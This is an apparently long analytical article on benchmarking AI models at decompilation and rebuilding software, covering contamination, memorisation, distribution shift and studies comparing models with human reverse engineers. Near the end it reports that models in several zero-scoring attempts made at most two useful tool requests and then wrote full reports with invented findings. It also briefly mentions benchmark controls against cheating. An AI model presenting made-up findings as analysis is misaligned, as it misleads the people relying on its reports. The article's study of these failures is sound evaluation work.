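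The strict standard alone doesn't explain this, because both benchmarks use it. Opus 4.7 also rarely came close to passing on ProgramBench, whereas failed attempts on MirrorCode usually passed most of the tests.

Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, compared with the $251 for gotree, and gotree's 14 hours would have exceeded ProgramBench's time limit. Yang and colleagues argue that the limits did not hold the models back, because the agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs. But the agents may have stopped early because they lacked tests that would have shown their programs were wrong.

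An agent in ProgramBench can write its own tests by running the original program. Opus 4.7 used 23% of its actions to run or inspect the original, but it had to guess which features and unusual cases would matter. MirrorCode's visible tests show the agent what kinds of input to expect and immediately reveal many of its mistakes. Later agents could solve some ProgramBench tasks without this help, so visible tests are useful but not essential.

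The two teams also disagreed about which tasks are fair. Epoch AI selected programs for which the agent has enough information. Yang and colleagues accepted any behaviour that an agent could observe by running the program, provided it was the same each time. They argue that there is no general way to distinguish important behaviour from accidental detail. For example, the eighth decimal place of a result may be essential in one program but not in another.

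ProgramBench's own audit found no tests for commands or options missing from the documentation. The company Vetto was less satisfied, and its *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 new tasks with stricter controls for fairness, duplicate tests and ways of cheating. Vetto points out that the documentation contains only part of the specification, so the agent has to work out the rest by experiment. That makes the task less constrained but not unfair, because a test is unfair only when no sensible experiment would reveal the behaviour it checks.

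The scores and costs don't show how much each difference contributed. A better experiment would run the same agent on the same programs with and without visible tests, and vary the budget separately.

### Everything in one file

ProgramBench also shows how models organise a program when they are free to choose. Yang and colleagues compared the originals with the code from the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests.

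| | Original programs | Models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Median number of code files | 15 | 3 |
| Median number of functions (Opus 4.7 only) | 133 | 39 |
| Average lines per function (Opus 4.7 only) | 25 | 29 |

The models put most of their code into a few files, and 60% of the attempts used three or fewer. Some models barely revised their code. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one step, and in about 40% of its attempts it never changed a file after creating it.

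Human programmers would usually divide a program of this size into smaller parts, because others have to read it and change it later. Yang and colleagues see a gap in the models' ability to design software, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The models were told to reproduce the program's behaviour exactly, the tests measured nothing else, and nobody was going to maintain the result, so putting everything in one file may have been reasonable. The models also wrote in Python more often than in any other language, and Python programs are usually shorter than the same programs in C, Go or Rust. Some programs may also be shorter because they lack features, since an attempt had to pass only 75% of the tests to be included in the comparison.

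A poor structure should matter more when the program has to grow. SlopCodeBench, which appears in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, measures how code deteriorates over a series of checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest listed effort, solved 69% of the checkpoints by the "core" measure but only 16% by the strict one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74% and 14%. These much newer models can evidently write code whose main features work at most stages, but they rarely get everything right as the program develops. The scores alone don't show how many of the failures come from bad structure and how many from ordinary mistakes.

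### Is a long task just many short ones?

The success on gotree may be less impressive if the program is a collection of small exercises, as a reader argues in a comment below Epoch AI's announcement of MirrorCode. The reader says the target programs consist mostly of standard functions with many examples in the training data and have little overall architecture, so a model only has to do many easy things one after another. The reader also finds 56% a poor result for such favourable conditions, particularly as the successes are concentrated among the simplest programs.

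Some of the ProgramBench results fit this argument. Roughly the same programs were hard for every model. Scores were higher on simple command-line tools such as fzf, which searches lists, and much lower on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. In a tool with 40 separate commands, a mistake in one command may leave the other 39 intact. In an interpreter, how the program stores values affects almost every operation, so the parts are harder to build separately. But the PHP interpreter is also much larger, which could explain some of the difference.

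One problem with the argument is that someone has to divide up the task. A binary already contains separate functions, and in a matching project the model receives them one at a time. In MirrorCode the agent sees only the program's behaviour. Epoch AI stresses that the agent must devise a structure for the whole program and cannot just translate it piece by piece. For example, the agent has to decide which commands can share code and how to store the data they all use.

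A long task made of easy pieces can also fail, because uncorrected mistakes add up. Greenblatt therefore puts more weight on error recovery.

The contrast between the benchmarks gives this reply some support. Both sets of targets contain command-line programs that one could divide in similar ways, but Opus 4.7 did far better when it had tests that exposed its mistakes. The budgets and the choice of programs also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

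Extra steps help a model little if it can't recognise what went wrong and make a useful change. On ProgramBench, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, compared with 157 for Opus 4.7, and cost about seven times as much, but it passed 95% of the tests on fewer programs.

The two explanations also depend on each other. Dividing the work well helps make recovery possible, because errors in separate pieces are easier to find and fixing them is less likely to break something else. A program that can be split up isn't necessarily trivial to rebuild, since most professional software also consists largely of routine functions. However, rebuilding a program doesn't require deciding what it should do.

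### From a given program to an open request

Some newer benchmarks leave part of that decision to the model. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses instructions that read like ordinary messages between colleagues and leave out many details. Because a fixed set of tests would reject good solutions that made different choices, a "validation agent" follows recipes written by experts to write tests that suit each solution. The benchmark also scores whether the code follows the existing project's conventions, including some that the instructions don't mention.

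An incomplete specification does not rule out automatic checking, but it makes the checker more complicated. Another model has to judge what the solution was meant to do and how to test it, and that model can make mistakes. Checking a decompilation against the original binary requires no such judgement.

Models already do well at building web applications from scratch. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) in November. Each test cost $22 on average and took about 40 minutes.

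Longer projects are harder to get completely right. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding platform Replit uses to choose its models. An agent builds 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tests each finished product in a browser, as a user would, by following a set of test plans. There are 544 plans, an average of 32 per product, and a build passes only if every one succeeds.

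The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. If the plans were independent, a 98% success rate on 32 of them would produce a flawless product about 52% of the time. The gap is therefore about what one would expect from small errors adding up, even if the models have no special weakness at large projects. The lower figure still matters more to someone who needs a working product.

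Across three releases of one model family, the share of builds of ViBench's public products that worked completely on the first try rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost fell by more than half. However, Catasta modelled the products on widely used software, so the agent didn't have to discover what people might want. ViBench's tasks are therefore closer to rebuilding a program than to designing a new product.

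Ordinary work is often more open-ended than any of these tests. In 2025, METR tried to capture the difference by rating its own test tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These include whether resources are limited, whether a mistake may be irreversible, whether the environment changes during the work, whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time, whether it has to seek out information, and whether it lacks a ready-made way to check the result.

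Matching a function has almost none of these features. The original bytes stay the same, and a failed draft does no damage. Changing a product that people already use can have most of them. A bad update may destroy customers' data, colleagues may be editing the same code, and the people asking for a feature may disagree about what it should do.

METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 messiness factors, and none had more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. The models in that study are now old, and even the messier half of its tasks was fairly tidy compared with ordinary work. METR's list of factors includes both missing checks and missing constraints, so we can't tell from the lower scores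 on messy tasks which of the two hurt performance more.

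## Telling recall from working out what code does

Most programs in decompilation benchmarks are public, and so are the programs that agents rebuild in MirrorCode and ProgramBench. A model may have seen their source code in training. If it succeeds by remembering that code, its score is a poor guide to how it would do on programs with unpublished source, which are mostly what people want decompilers for.

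### Three things called pattern matching

People who doubt that models understand code often describe them as matching patterns. The phrase covers three different abilities:

- Repeating means reproducing text from the training data.
- Adapting means finding a similar known case and altering it to fit the new one.
- Applying a procedure means following steps that give the right answer across a whole range of cases, including cases unlike any in training.

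Suppose a binary contains a bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. This one sorts from high to low and leaves the first number where it is. A model that only recalls the textbook version would write code that sorts from low to high and can move every number, including the first. A model that adapts what it recalls might notice the reversed comparison but miss that the loop starts at the second number. A model that traces what each instruction does to each value would get both details right, and could do the same for an unpublished sorting method.

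The three abilities lead to different predictions when an evaluator changes the test:

| Change to the test | Repeating | Adapting | Applying a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, reworded | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Same structure, new numbers | gives the old answer | usually succeeds | succeeds |
| Familiar program, unfamiliar processor | fails | fails unless a known case is close enough | succeeds if it knows what the instructions do |
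| Unfamiliar program, familiar processor | fails | gets the familiar parts right | succeeds, apart from slips |

A real model probably does all three, sometimes within one function. A lower score on the changed test doesn't prove the model relied on recall, because the changed version may simply be harder. One way to control for difficulty is to run a tool that can't rely on recall, such as Ghidra, on both versions.

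Wu and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking models to add in base 9 or to run a version of Python in which list indexes start at one, and the models did much worse than under the usual rules. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues put new names and numbers into school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell, especially when the numbers changed.

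### What pure repetition looks like

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and deliberately mixed in up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but rose sharply at around 100.

The team then altered the problems, changing only the wording in one version and only the numbers in the other. The largest model solved at most two of the 5,000 problems in either version, however many copies of the originals it had trained on, so it had learned nothing it could adapt to the changes.

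Adding randomness to the models' output also showed that they were repeating memorised solutions. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40. One unexpected word can divert a model from a memorised solution, and these models lacked the mathematical ability to recover.

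The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a modern model relies on repetition. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, and leading models train on very large amounts of text.

### Searching the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Developers usually check for it by searching for long runs of identical words, which misses a problem that someone has rephrased or solved in another programming language.

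In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these equivalents, which they call semantic duplicates, in the published training data of the language model OLMo 3. They searched 1% of the main training text and all the data from the later stages of training. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a Gemini model judged whether the closest matches were the same problem.

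All 257 MBPP problems the team checked had at least one semantic duplicate, though none had an exact copy. Of 468 problems from the programming contest site CodeForces, 77.5% had at least one semantic duplicate, and harder problems had duplicates about as often as easy ones. The share fell to 28% when the team considered only the single closest match for each CodeForces problem. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the team found exact copies of about half the problems in the data for reinforcement learning.

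A C version of MBPP is one of the standard tests for decompilers, including SK2Decompile and AutoDecompiler. A copy of an MBPP problem in the training data would typically pair a description with source code, but a decompiler starts from machine code or pseudo-code, so it must recognise the problem before it can benefit from contamination. It can then fill gaps with what solutions to that problem usually look like, so a high score on MBPP may partly reflect familiarity with the exercises.

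Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much training on duplicates helps. They trained OLMo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on that half, on the other half, and on a different benchmark from the same field. They paired MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that take several steps to solve, with another set of detective stories, and MBPP with HumanEval.

| Further training | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
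|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66% | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR: rewritten stories | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| MBPP: none | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP: equivalent Python problems | 55% | 54% | 67% |

The exact copies of MBPP produced something close to pure repetition, with a large gain on the copied problems and almost none elsewhere. With MuSR, the gain extended to stories the model had not seen but not to the other detective benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, and it fits the description of adapting. The exception was the equivalent MBPP problems, which raised the HumanEval score by 12 percentage points. The team suspects these problems were varied enough to force the model to learn something more widely useful.

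The MBPP results are noisy, since the model's scores on the two halves differed by about six points even before the extra training. The training material also included step-by-step solutions, mostly from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, so some of the gain on MuSR may come from learning how that model approaches murder mysteries.

In a more realistic experiment, duplicates replaced 500 of 10,000 clean training examples. OLMo 3 then scored 66% on the MuSR stories with duplicates and 54% on the others, compared with 50% after clean training. Qwen3 also improved on the stories with duplicates, but not on the others. A small share of duplicates therefore seems enough to raise scores on the duplicated problems, but the effect on other problems is uncertain.

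Spiesberger and colleagues caution that their results do not debunk language models. They conclude that benchmark gains come from both real improvement and growing exposure to material that resembles the tests.

### Programs the model can't recite

Most leading AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI instead screened the target programs for evidence that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed this screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorisation, so recalling the source code was neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

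The screen doesn't show how much memory helped. The programs with signs of memorisation may also have been larger or more complicated, so a fair comparison would need memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty. A model that can't recite a program may still know its file format or main algorithm from elsewhere. Epoch AI accepts that memory may have contributed, but expects the ability to carry over to a codebase the models have never seen.

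On the benchmark's current leaderboard, the agent has to rebuild each program twice, usually once in Go and once in Ada, which appears much less often in training data. A model that remembers a program in another language can't copy it directly into Ada, but it could still translate it, which is much easier than working out the program from its behaviour. The leaderboard averages the results for the two languages, so it doesn't show how much the choice of language matters.

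Old video games offer a more natural test. The original source code of Snowboard Kids 2 is not public, so Claude could not have memorized it. Some of the game's functions may come from libraries that other games also use and that fans have already decompiled, and Lewis gave Claude similar functions with their solutions. Claude could have adapted much of its code from these sources, but repetition can't explain the whole project, because each function had to match the original bytes.

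### Do the names give it away?

The cleanest test would be a program written after the model's training ended, but decompilation benchmarks mostly use older public code. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark as procedural, but the procedure generates the answer key, not new programs. The binaries come from existing public projects, with all names and types replaced by placeholders such as VAR1 and TYPE1. The model must then recover the originals.

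The researchers removed duplicate functions so that none from their training set would reappear in the test set. This doesn't remove the projects' code from the models' original training data. Different functions from one project may also end up in both the researchers' training set and the test set, which would let a model learn that project's naming conventions.

Names are still useful for detecting recall. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time. So if a model often recovers the exact original function names from a stripped binary, the program was probably in its training data, unless the names are obvious.

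The seven models they tested came nowhere near that. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave credit for synonyms, the best score for function names was 0.38 on 32-bit x86 (an older relative of x86-64), 0.16 on x86-64, 0.13 on ARM and 0.07 on MIPS, a processor family common in embedded devices. The models had 13 to 15 billion parameters and dated from 2023 to 2025. Larger models can memorise more, so the low scores don't rule out recall in current ones. The ARM and MIPS collections are only about a quarter the size of the x86-64 one, so they probably contain different programs, which may partly explain the gaps between processors.

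The models did even worse on 500 functions from real ARM firmware, the built-in software of small devices, where their scores for function names were close to zero. Won and colleagues give the example of `HAL_delay`, a name that is common in firmware but was missing from the training data. A model could understand that the function waits and still have no way to arrive at the prefix "HAL", which stands for "hardware abstraction layer". Poor name recovery is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the code.

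### Disguised code

Software companies and malware writers often obfuscate their code, which means disguising it to make it hard to analyse without changing what it does. For example, x + y can become (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y), where XOR and AND compare the numbers bit by bit. For 5 and 3 this gives 6 + 2, which is still 8. Other methods add branches that never run, or break up loops and send every step through one central switch.

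Obfuscation should make it harder for a model to repeat code it has memorized, because the obfuscated text no longer resembles anything familiar. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) applied six kinds of obfuscation, alone and in combination, to programs from public coding exercises. It asked models to turn the resulting pseudo-code back into a clean version, then scored how similar their output was to the pseudo-code of the unobfuscated programs.

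| Model | Preparation | One disguise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDEOB | trained to remove disguises | 78% | 58% |
| ReCopilot | trained on other binary tasks | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general reasoning model | 70% | 63% |

ChatDEOB, the specialist model, did best on code disguised in only one way, but it lost 20 points when all six disguises were present, while DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7. The researchers conclude that reasoning holds up better than specialised knowledge under heavy disguise. We would expect this result if ChatDEOB were adapting known examples and DeepSeek-R1 were working out more of what the code does.

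The scores give only weak support for that conclusion. Code with a single disguise already scores 72% before any model processes it, so DeepSeek-R1's attempt to clean it up made it slightly less similar to the original on average. The measure combines estimated similarity in meaning with overlap in features such as parameters and function calls. Nobody ran the code, so a correct simplification in an unusual style could lose points while a wrong one gained them. The starting score presumably also falls as disguises are added, so the 63% is hard to interpret. On 500 functions from malicious programs, ChatDEOB preserved meaning better than DeepSeek-R1.

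With five worked examples in the prompt, the score of CodeLlama, an older Meta model, rose from 68% to 73%, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 70%. The researchers suggest that examples interfere with a reasoning model's own thinking, but DeepSeek-R1's score barely changed, which is poor evidence of interference. CodeLlama does seem to have benefited from having examples to adapt. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these comparisons may not hold for current ones.

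A reliable procedure can still have a narrow range. D810, a traditional tool that uses hand-written rules, raised the textual similarity to the original from 27% to 83% when undoing the central switch, while the best language model reached 49%. But the researchers left D810 out of the tests with combined disguises because it can't process them.

### Changing the processor

A distribution shift occurs when a system is tested on different kinds of cases from those it was trained or tuned on. Compiling the same functions for another processor is a clean example because the source code and its purpose stay the same.

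Kohli and colleagues did this with their 500 C functions. AArch64 is the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones, and RISC-V is a newer open design. The figures are re-executability rates.

| Method | Input | x86-64 | 32-bit x86 | AArch64 | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | assembly | 22% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 32% | 33% | 29% | 13% |
| SK2Decompile | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 39% | 42% | 36% | 19% |
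| FidelityGPT | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 39% | 43% | 36% | 32% |
| Agent4Decompile | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 64% | 68% | 63% | 61% |

The most telling result is the fall from 22% to 0% between two closely related processors. The 32-bit design shares most of its common instructions with x86-64, but it has fewer registers, and functions usually receive their arguments in memory rather than registers. Only 1% of LLM4Decompile's outputs for the 32-bit version compiled with an interface that the tests could call. The model had probably learned to look for arguments in particular registers, without learning a more general way to find where a function gets its data. A person who could read x86-64 assembly would only need to learn a few new conventions to read the 32-bit version.

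The systems that read pseudo-code did as well on 32-bit x86 as on x86-64. Ghidra's engineers had already written rules for each processor, and its output looks much the same for all of them. Much of these systems' ability to handle a new processor therefore comes from Ghidra. SK2Decompile was trained on IDA Pro's pseudo-code but also did fairly well on Ghidra's, so it can handle at least a modest change in style.

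Most methods did worse on RISC-V, but Agent4Decompile, which can repair its drafts, scored only three points lower there than on x86-64. Its rate fell to 41% on microcontrollers that use Thumb-2, a compact set of ARM instructions, but was still well ahead of the next best method.

Kohli and colleagues also removed the names that some binaries retain. If a model had been recognising public functions by name and reciting them, its re-executability should have fallen sharply, but for the four best methods it hardly changed. These methods may still have recognised some functions by their structure or unusual constants, but they evidently didn't depend on the names.

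Re-executability fell steadily as compiler optimisation increased from O0 to O3. This is weaker evidence of recall than the processor results, because most of these systems had trained on all four levels and optimised code is harder to decompile even when it is familiar. Won and colleagues found a similar drop for variable names on x86-64. Qwen2.5's score fell from 0.21 at O0 to 0.05 at O1, since an optimising compiler removes many of the clues to what a variable was. Its scores for function names did not fall.

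### Changing the source language

Kohli and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.1 translate 50 of the C functions into five other languages. They checked the translations with the tests for the C versions, so each function computes the same thing in every language. The translated code is new, although the exercises behind it are public. They then compiled the translations and asked Google's Gemma 4 to recover each function from Ghidra's pseudo-code, either in the language it was compiled from or in C. Gemma had one chance to fix compiler errors.

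| Language of the original | Recovered in the same language | Recovered in C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Go | 16% | no more than 16% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

The large drop from C has several causes. Between 80% and 88% of the C++ and Rust outputs compiled but had the wrong signature, so the tests could not call them. Some of these may still have contained the right computation. Most of the Fortran outputs ran, but 82% gave wrong results. Go and Rust programs also contain a lot of supporting code, for example to manage memory or to stop the program when it reads past the end of a list, and Gemma had difficulty separating this code from the function itself.

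For every language except Go, the model did better when it wrote C than when it wrote the original language. Where only the C version passed the tests, the model had worked out, or recognised, what the function computes but couldn't write it correctly in the original language. Ghidra's C-like output probably also makes C easier to write. A single score for "decompiling Rust" wouldn't show whether the model failed to identify what a function computes or failed to write it in Rust.

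### From curated functions to real libraries

Benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP consist mainly of short functions that take simple values, while real libraries use types that their own programmers defined. Liu, Raff and Micinski tested the same tools on both kinds of code, and the decompilers trained on assembly did not transfer well to library code. Between 58% and 86% of Nova's outputs compiled on the established benchmarks, but only 11% compiled on library functions from GitHub. When GLM-5.2, a general model with no special training for decompilation, was given the same assembly for those library functions, 41% of its outputs compiled.

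The two models differ in size, in training data and in what their training rewarded. Any of these could explain the gap, so Liu, Raff and Micinski don't conclude that special training taught Nova only the benchmarks and that general ability is what transfers. Nova also failed to produce usable code for about a quarter of the library functions. Its design needs a lot of memory for long inputs, with one function requiring 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, and this limits what Nova can process regardless of how well it understands code.

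GLM-5.2 also had trouble with the library functions, as the scores for working code show. The benchmark columns give the share that passed the supplied tests, and the last column gives the share that matched the original on every generated input.

| Tool | HumanEval | MBPP | Library functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays' output | 61% | 70% | 71% |
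| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 72% | 76% | 28% |
| Nova, from assembly | 34% | 41% | 3% |

Ghidra does not draw on memory of earlier programs, and its scores are similar in all three columns, so the library functions are not simply harder to analyse. GLM-5.2's scores also held up when it started from Hex-Rays' pseudo-code, but it lost most of its success when it worked from assembly.

The treatment of types probably explains much of this. Ghidra can leave an unknown field as a memory offset, while a model that writes natural-looking C has to make up a name for it. On the established benchmarks, at most 2% of outputs contained an invented field. On real functions with known vulnerabilities, which use many project-specific types, the figure was 56% to 72% for Nova, SK2Decompile and GLM-5.2 working from assembly.

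Contamination is a problem for real code too. The library functions are public, and GLM-5.2 may well have seen some of them. They are useful as a test because they are complex, but they don't show how a model would do on code it has never seen.

### Asking more than once

A single correct answer may be luck, so an evaluator can ask the same question several times, along with close variants of it, and give credit only if every answer is right.

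Scores will be lower by this standard even for a model that remembers nothing, because random errors add up. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent tries all right only about 86% of the time. Inconsistency alone is therefore not a sign of memorisation. It would be much stronger evidence of memorisation if a model always got the original right and always got its variants wrong.

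An evaluator could test for recall by making small changes to a known function, such as reversing a comparison or starting a loop one step later, and compiling each version. A decompiler would get credit only if it recovered every version. Running it several times on each version would distinguish random errors from a tendency to write the familiar function regardless of what the binary does.

### Experts recognise patterns too

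Human experts rely heavily on recognition. In 1973, Chase and Simon showed chess players a board for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better than weaker players with positions from real games, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage fell steeply under this distribution shift, but that doesn't mean they can't really play chess. Experienced reverse engineers also recognise a compiler's usual patterns without working through them each time.

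If recognition is a normal part of expertise, it is more useful to ask how far a model's skill extends than whether it matches patterns. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this view, that developers can add all common tasks to the training data and need not care about unfamiliar ones. They consider this a valid position but say that developers who take it should be open about it. They also doubt that interpolating perfectly between known cases would be equivalent to handling new ones.

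A decompiler that recognizes common cases well will be useful for ordinary software, since most functions are routine. Recognition is less useful for security work, because malware writers can choose a form of obfuscation because existing tools handle it badly, and the device an analyst needs to examine may use an uncommon processor.

An expert reverse engineer who doesn't recognize a piece of code can also look up each instruction in the manual and trace the program by hand, however slowly. LLM4Decompile showed no sign of a similar fallback on 32-bit x86. Newer general models may have one, especially if they can run code and check their own work, but the tests on other processors don't separate this ability from Ghidra's help, because the best systems started from Ghidra's output.

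A more direct experiment would be to invent a processor, give a model its manual, and ask it to decompile newly written programs without a traditional decompiler. Remembering assembly code for existing processors would help little, and the model would have to apply the rules in the manual. It might still recognise a standard algorithm partway through, as a human expert would, so some of the programs should do unusual things.

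## Whether passing the check carries over to other work

An unfamiliar processor or source language changes what a decompiler has to read, but the job stays the same. People who take success at decompilation as a sign of wider ability usually have a larger step in mind. They may expect one or more of the following:

- Code that passes its tests is finished and ready to use.
- A model that can decompile a program also understands it.
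- Training on tasks with a checker makes a model better at other tasks, including some without one.

Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

### From passing tests to finished work

Tests cover only part of what makes software acceptable to its maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a small attempt to measure the rest. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

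The agent's code passed those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) without further work. Eleven of the 15 had already failed the tests. The other four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, two had other quality problems, and one did not do its main job correctly.

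One task was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero, which is impossible. The check never affects the result, so testing the function's output can't reveal it, but everyone who reads the code has to work out why it is there.

METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a passing attempt. That is roughly a third of the average time the maintainers took to write a solution from scratch, so the agent's code was useful even though it was unfinished.

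In March 2026, METR reported a larger study in which four maintainers of three Python projects judged 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. Even on this scale, the models' merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke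 unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. Similarly, some decompiled functions pass every supplied test and still misbehave.

METR does not conclude that the models could not produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better prompts and a better setup would probably fix many of the quality problems. The agent in the earlier study also had only basic tools, and the two projects in that study have stricter standards than most software projects. On the other hand, the maintainers in the larger study agreed to ignore missing tests, which made them more lenient than usual. No model in either study is newer than autumn 2025, so the gap may have changed considerably since then.

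Some of the gap should be easy to close. For example, an agent can correct its own formatting if it has a program that checks it. It is much harder to check automatically whether other people will find a design easy to change later.

How much of this applies to decompilation depends on what the code is for. The matched code of Snowboard Kids 2 is finished for anyone who wants an exact copy, but someone who wants to modify the game would have more work to do.

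### Do people understand more with a model's help?

Reverse engineers often want an explanation of a program rather than its source code. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested how much language models help people to reach one. They recruited 24 people who described themselves as experts and 24 who described themselves as novices. Each participant studied two programs of about 450 lines:

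- RPC is a server that encodes, compresses and encrypts its messages.
- Secrets is a file manager that encrypts its users' files.

Both programs contain weaknesses that let an attacker read a secret text, and the participants had to explain how. They worked in IDA Pro and could not run the programs. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they could also ask a model such as GPT-4o to summarise a function, suggest names, or look for vulnerabilities. Two researchers graded each written explanation on seven checkpoints, with an eighth point for a completely correct solution.

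The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent. With a model, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a 98% increase before rounding. Their rate no longer differed significantly from that of the experts, who gained little or nothing.

The models were most helpful with published algorithms. On 13 functions that contain such an algorithm, they suggested a suitable name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the other functions, the models did so 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts with access to a model spent far less time on four functions with standard algorithms, but far more on two with custom logic.

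The scoring may have exaggerated the benefit. Three of the seven checkpoints for RPC, and two for Secrets, give credit for naming a published algorithm, which a novice could do by repeating the model's answer. The understanding rate also rises when someone learns the same amount in less time, so a doubled rate doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much.

Basque and colleagues found other signs that a model's output does not replace a person's own analysis. Participants who created more names, types and comments themselves tended to score higher, but the study found no such link for those the model added directly. Three participants each reported a nonexistent memory error in RPC after a model suggested it. People who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities scored lower on average, though they may have asked because they were already stuck.

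### Models working alone on the same programs

GPT-4o and the other models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine models, most of them newer. The models worked without human help, controlling IDA Pro through a set of tools and writing an explanation at the end. Like the human participants, they could not run the programs. Each model made five attempts per program, and GPT-5.1 graded the results. In a sample of 200, its grades matched those of human graders 94.5% of the time.

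The table shows average scores out of seven for the human groups and six of the models.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The three best models scored about as well as the top ten people on both programs and took around 11 minutes for each, while the people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Doria and colleagues picked the top ten by understanding rate, so the group may leave out slower people with excellent scores. Some of the ten may also have had a model's help, because the ranking covered all 48 participants, including those who had such help.

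This is good evidence that the strongest models can both decompile and explain a binary. They had no compiler, tests or byte comparison to check their explanations with, so their scores can't be the result of retrying until a check passed. However, the programs are tiny and each question has a definite answer. The paper by Basque and colleagues also describes both solutions, and some of the newer models may have been trained on it.

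A weaker model can score poorly because it lacks one skill, even if it has another that the task requires. Gemma 4 averaged 3.2 on RPC when it had to request each piece of code through IDA Pro, but scored a perfect 7.0 when Doria and colleagues put Ghidra's output for the whole program into the prompt. It could evidently understand the code but had trouble finding its way around the program. In 12 of the 17 zero-scoring attempts across all models, the model made at most two useful requests and then wrote a full report with invented findings.

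Doria and colleagues also tested whether perfect decompilation would help by making the tool return a function's original source code instead of pseudo-code. The average score across all nine models rose by 0.8 points on RPC and 0.6 on Secrets. The leading commercial models did not improve significantly, perhaps because two of the three were already close to the maximum score. So imperfect pseudo-code was no longer much of an obstacle for the best models on programs of this size.

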